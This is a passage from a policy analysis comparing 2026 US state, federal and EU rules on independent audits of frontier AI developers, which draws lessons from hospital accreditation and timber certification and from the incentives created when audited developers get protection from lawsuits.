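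| California SB 813 | None | Whatever the developer agrees to | Criteria for IVOs | IVO can lose its status | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | None | Whatever the developer agrees to | Register of auditors | Auditor can lose registration | 1 January 2029 |
| Connecticut pilot | None | Whatever the IVO's programme requires | Depends on the IVO | IVO can lose approval, developer can lose verification | 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031 |
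| Virginia HB 797 | None | None | None specified | None | Study ordered in April 2026 |
| Federal bill (June draft) | Audits by a licensed IVO every six months | Unredacted materials, staff and records | Combined findings for all developers | Referral to the attorney general | Not yet law |

Of these laws, only Illinois's requires frontier developers to be audited, and no auditor has yet started work under any of them.

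### Illinois requires an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. California and New York already had safety and reporting laws for large AI developers, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois went further by requiring an annual independent audit. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the duty applies to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, and only the state attorney general can enforce it.

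The developer must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the developer is complying with the act. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an official analysis that compares several states' measures, the auditor's report must include any material deviation from the act and the reason for it, an assessment of the developer's internal controls, the information the auditors reviewed, and the auditors' conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report.

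The right of access is the biggest gain over a private scheme. METR got a fuller set of transcripts from OpenAI because the company agreed to provide them, while an auditor in Illinois could cite a legal duty. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can also read the audit reports. The public gets a summary and, according to a guide by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, a redacted version of the report within 30 days.

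The audit will help most with records of failures. Carahsoft notes that a developer must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of learning of it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The act requires a report before a developer releases a substantially modified model, which would leave out many of the small changes developers make every week. An auditor checking a catastrophic-risk framework would have little reason to ask who owned the books in the training data.

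The penalties are tiny compared with the largest developers' revenue. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $3 million in about 23 minutes. If each missed audit counted as one violation, a developer that refused for five years would pay at most $13 million. Five audits at the second assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose would cost $5 million or more, so a developer with nothing to hide would probably save money by complying. But if a developer expected an audit to expose something that would cost it $100 million, paying the fines would be cheaper. Most developers will presumably comply anyway, because openly breaking a safety law would alarm customers and invite harsher laws. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

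The developer still chooses its auditor. Carahsoft reports that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, but the auditor can presumably still collect a fee and hope to be rehired the next year. A developer with very little revenue would escape the audit. Safe Superintelligence may be one such developer, and it has no business customers to put pressure on it.

### California licenses the auditors

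California's legislators have tried repeatedly to require audits. The Assembly committee lists bills on frontier models, automated decisions, health care and companion chatbots that required audits at some stage, but none had become law with that requirement intact by July 2026. The bill that became the state's 2025 law on frontier AI originally required a yearly audit, with the results going to the attorney general, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill.

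Business groups opposed such duties on practical grounds, telling the legislature that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent", with no agreed procedures and no rules on auditors' conduct. The committee concluded that this was the main obstacle. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws meant to fix it, SB 813 and AB 1405.

Accounts of SB 813 conflict because the bill changed so much. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves the earlier versions. At first, the bill would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured somebody, its developer would have had a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care, meaning the court would assume the developer had been careful unless the victim proved otherwise. A later version dropped the presumption and created a seven-member state commission to write safety standards. The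 California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every use of AI, and the commission was later removed too.

SB 813 became law without its legal protection, though Weil writes that the bill failed. The Senate passed an earlier version by 31 votes to 7 and accepted the Assembly's final changes by 37 to 0 on 30 August. Newsom signed the bill on 9 September. It takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

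The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors gain and lose IVO status. No developer has to hire an IVO. An IVO may charge developers market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods, its funding and any changes to its governance, but the report doesn't have to include its findings about any developer. The IVO can remove trade secrets if it explains what kind of information it removed and why.

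In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that meets the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives developers very little reward for being audited, since a court would probably have let a careful developer bring up its audit anyway.

AB 1405 covers auditors more broadly. From 2029, auditors must join a public register before they can sell an audit of the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They can't check their own work, and for 12 months they can't send someone to audit a part of a company where that person had major responsibilities. They also can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from working there for a year afterwards, but the legislature dropped this, so they can still take a job there if they wait until the audit is over to negotiate.

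The auditor gives its report to the company that paid for it. The report must list any important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. That information would be very useful to customers, but the law doesn't require anyone to show them the report. The auditor must keep its evidence for ten years.

Illinois will require audits a year before California's register opens. California's two laws will license auditors but won't require anyone to hire them. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". She expects California to require audits later.

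### Connecticut, Virginia and Congress

Connecticut offers developers a slightly larger reward. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026), the state's broad AI law of May 2026 included a pilot programme for IVOs, but the legislature soon replaced that programme with a similar one in a consumer protection bill. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Each applicant proposes which harms it will guard against, how much risk is acceptable and how it will measure success.

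A developer can use its verification by an independent verification organization (IVO) as evidence if a private person sues over an injury or property damage, but only for the specific harms the IVO checked. It can't use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. It also can't use the verification if it acted recklessly, misrepresented important information to the IVO, or ignored a correction the IVO required.

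The ban on misrepresentation could make the pilot a modest tool for disclosure, because a developer that lies to its IVO loses the protection it was paying for. It is less clear whether an omission counts as misrepresentation. The act also requires each IVO to reassess a model after a material change, and lists a change to the training data as an example. To do that, the IVO must know what the data was before and be told about the change. This comes closer to a rule on training data and updates than anything in the Illinois act, although neither the information about the earlier data nor the notice of the change has to become public.

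The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it starts. By then the department may have seen a few developers verified and no lawsuits finished, so it will probably learn more about which developers volunteer than about whether verification prevents harm.

Virginia first proposed to license IVOs through its information technology agency (VPAP, *HB797*, 2026). The enacted version only directs a legislative commission to study whether licensing is feasible (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026). Fathom (2026), which promotes the IVO idea, called this landmark legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*), though the act doesn't require one.

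The federal proposal is much stronger. Weil describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, which would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs that report to federal officials. It succeeded a June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Under that draft, as the California committee summarises it, a federal centre would license the IVOs, review their audits, refer problems to the attorney general and discipline bad IVOs. This would both require developers to be inspected and license the inspectors, which no state has done for frontier developers. But the bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January.

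Technology companies' usual objection is that states are creating a patchwork of rules. When TechNet, a trade association, opposed SB 813, it pointed to proposals in Ohio and Connecticut and warned that developers could face conflicting ideas of best practice. An IVO in Connecticut could choose a different acceptable level of risk from one in California. A federal law might solve this, as might a private scheme whose audits every state accepted. SB 813 moves slightly in that direction by directing the agency to accept, where practicable, audits that a company has already had for similar purposes.

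### Europe's code and the White House accord

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign and follow to show that they comply with the act. Developers that don't do so have to satisfy the Commission in some other way. Meta declined to sign in 2025 but still has to obey the act.

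Signatories must have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip these tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked early for qualified evaluators and found none, for instance after a public call lasting 20 working days.

To be "qualified" under the code, evaluators need expertise in the risk and in testing models, good information security, and a willingness to protect confidential information. To be "independent", they can have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. California's law defines the independence of IVOs in very similar words but omits "financial", presumably because its drafters expected developers to pay them.

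The code also addresses two problems that Brundage and colleagues found in earlier testing. Developers must give evaluators adequate access, information and time, and can't store or analyse the evaluators' test questions and results without permission. What counts as adequate is open to dispute. Developers must send their risk reports to the EU's AI Office, along with any reports from outside evaluators, but they have to publish only a summary, and only if this would help to manage the risk.

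Desai's complaint that the White House accord doesn't define qualified or independent evaluators seems stronger when the accord is compared with the European code. A firm that got most of its income from one developer shouldn't pass the EU's test of independence, but it could carry out the audit promised in the accord, as could a consultancy that spent a week reading documents. The Federal Trade Commission can bring a deception case against a company that breaks a public promise, but this promise is so loose that a company would have difficulty breaking it.

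The EU also has some capacity to do its own checks. Stan reports that it appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026. Under the AI Act, such experts can alert the AI Office to a risk, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. A developer therefore can't be sure that the findings of the evaluator it chose will be final.

### Who is leading whom

*Governing AI through ethical standards* (Auld, Casovan, Clarke and Faveri, 2022) describes three pathways by which private standards can relate to the state. Companies may create private schemes to fend off regulation. Private groups may engage with the state to push it towards rules they like, or they may lead by example and inspire it to act later. In 2022 the four researchers thought that most ethical standards for AI fitted the second pathway.

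California's SB 813, the Connecticut pilot and the Virginia study still fit this pattern. But the main advocate was Fathom, a non-profit that turned the IVO idea into model legislation and sponsored SB 813, while the technology trade associations mostly opposed the effort.

Illinois and the federal bill look more like cases of inspiration. METR was reviewing Anthropic's risk reports in 2025, before any state required an audit, so legislators could see that outside review was possible. There is some pushing here too, because a developer that already submits to reviews has an advantage if its competitors must do the same. The EU code is also a case of inspiration, since it turned practices some developers had adopted voluntarily, such as written safety frameworks, into a way of complying with the law.

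The accord best fits the pathway of fending off regulation, because developers can cite it as a reason not to pass a stricter law. It isn't a pure case, since the White House was a party to it. AB 1405 doesn't fit any of the pathways well. The state stepped in to regulate private auditors after businesses complained that nobody was regulating them.

Anthropic has moved along these pathways itself. In 2024 it wanted industry, government and academics to work out a testing regime gradually. By June 2026 its chief executive was comparing frontier models to aircraft and calling for compulsory tests that could block a release. The company's proposed rules would have outside evaluators publish their own review of a developer's risk report, including whether its redactions were justified. That goes further than the Illinois law, under which the developer publishes a summary of the auditor's findings.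 But evaluators would not be allowed to disclose confidential details, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's work in the autumn show how much that exception can cover.

### Hospitals and timber

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays only hospitals that meet its conditions. Since 1965, hospitals have been able to show that they meet these conditions through accreditation by a private body, the Joint Commission, instead of a government inspection. Hospitals choose and pay their accreditor. Few could survive without Medicare patients, so the reward of Medicare payment is almost as powerful as a legal duty. A comparable reward for AI developers would be the right to sell to the federal government.

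Medicare checks the accreditors. Congress ended the Joint Commission's automatic privilege in 2008, so the commission now needs the Medicare agency's approval, as its competitors do. State inspectors also visit a sample of accredited hospitals soon after the private inspection. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared the results for 500 hospitals. State inspectors had found 157 that fell short of Medicare's requirements, and the Joint Commission had missed the problem at 123 of these. Some problems may have arisen between the two visits, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

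California and Connecticut have no similar plan to repeat a sample of their IVOs' work. Connecticut can withdraw an IVO's approval after a model it verified causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent, whereas Medicare's sample exposed the accreditor's mistakes without waiting for harm.

The hospital system has been much worse at informing the public. Federal law generally prevents the Medicare agency from releasing accreditors' inspection reports. In 2017 the agency proposed requiring accreditors to publish the reports themselves, then withdrew the plan because it might have conflicted with that law. A patient could therefore know that a hospital had passed without knowing what the inspectors had found. If a legislature wants an AI auditor's findings to be public, it should probably require that before developers and auditors get used to secrecy.

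The EU refused to give forest certificates this kind of official standing. Its timber regulation, which took effect in 2013, banned the sale of illegally logged wood and required importers to assess the risk in their supply chains. An importer could treat an FSC or PEFC certificate as evidence that the risk was low, but was still responsible if the wood turned out to be illegal. The EU accepted export licences as proof of legality only from governments with which it had special trade agreements.

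The EU's 2023 regulation on deforestation also doesn't accept certificates as proof. It requires importers to provide the coordinates of the land where the wood grew, which the certificate alone didn't supply. These rules gave the FSC a reason to collect more, and it has since added an optional module to help companies collect what the regulation requires.

Connecticut similarly keeps certificates out of cases brought by the state, and a regulator can investigate a verified developer as if it had no certificate. The hospital precedent is more attractive to developers because they would get something definite in return for opening their files, but it makes the inspector's mistakes matter much more.

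### Does protection from lawsuits buy weak audits?

The objection to giving certified AI developers legal protection is that a developer and its verifier would be trading away the rights of some potential plaintiffs who never agreed to rely on the certificate. The developer pays for an audit to get the protection, and if every licensed verifier offers the same protection, it has a strong incentive to choose the most lenient one. The protection then makes it harder for someone hurt by the model to win compensation.

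Supporters of the reward reply that few developers will volunteer for inspection without it, so there would be few inspections to protect the public. The law can also withhold the reward from developers that behave badly, as Connecticut does. Ball's plan to cancel a developer's protection when its verifier loses its licence would steer developers away from careless verifiers.

How much legal protection an audit should give a developer depends largely on whether courts can tell a good audit from a bad one. In an invented example, a developer expects to pay $400 million in injury claims. A strict audit costs $100 million, including the repairs it leads to, and a lenient one costs $10 million.

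| How courts treat the audit | Gain from a strict audit | Gain from a lenient audit |
|---|---|---|
| Any audit halves the claims | $100 million | $190 million |
| A strict audit halves them, a lenient one cuts them by an eighth | $100 million | $40 million |
| Courts ignore audits | Loss of $100 million | Loss of $10 million |

Automatic protection, as in the first row, favours the lenient auditor. If courts ignore audits, the developer won't pay for either one, unless the strict audit prevents enough accidents to be worth it. The table leaves out that possibility, which could change the answer for a developer whose model is really dangerous. The strict audit is the better buy only if courts give the two audits different weight. Even then, the lenient audit would be the better buy if it cut claims by more than $110 million, a little over half the reduction from the strict audit.

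California's final rule leaves this judgement to the courts. Judges and juries will often struggle with it, because even specialists find it very difficult to build tests that measure what they intend, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). AB 1405 should help a little, because a victim's lawyer who obtains the audit report could look for the section on what the auditor didn't see and ask the developer why the auditor didn't see it.

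A safer bargain would protect a developer only on matters its auditor had examined, and only if the findings were public. Connecticut already has the first condition. The second would give the developer a reason to publish, since unpublished findings would not protect it in court. But potential victims could also use published findings to decide where to look, so a developer with bad records might still prefer to forgo the audit and the protection.
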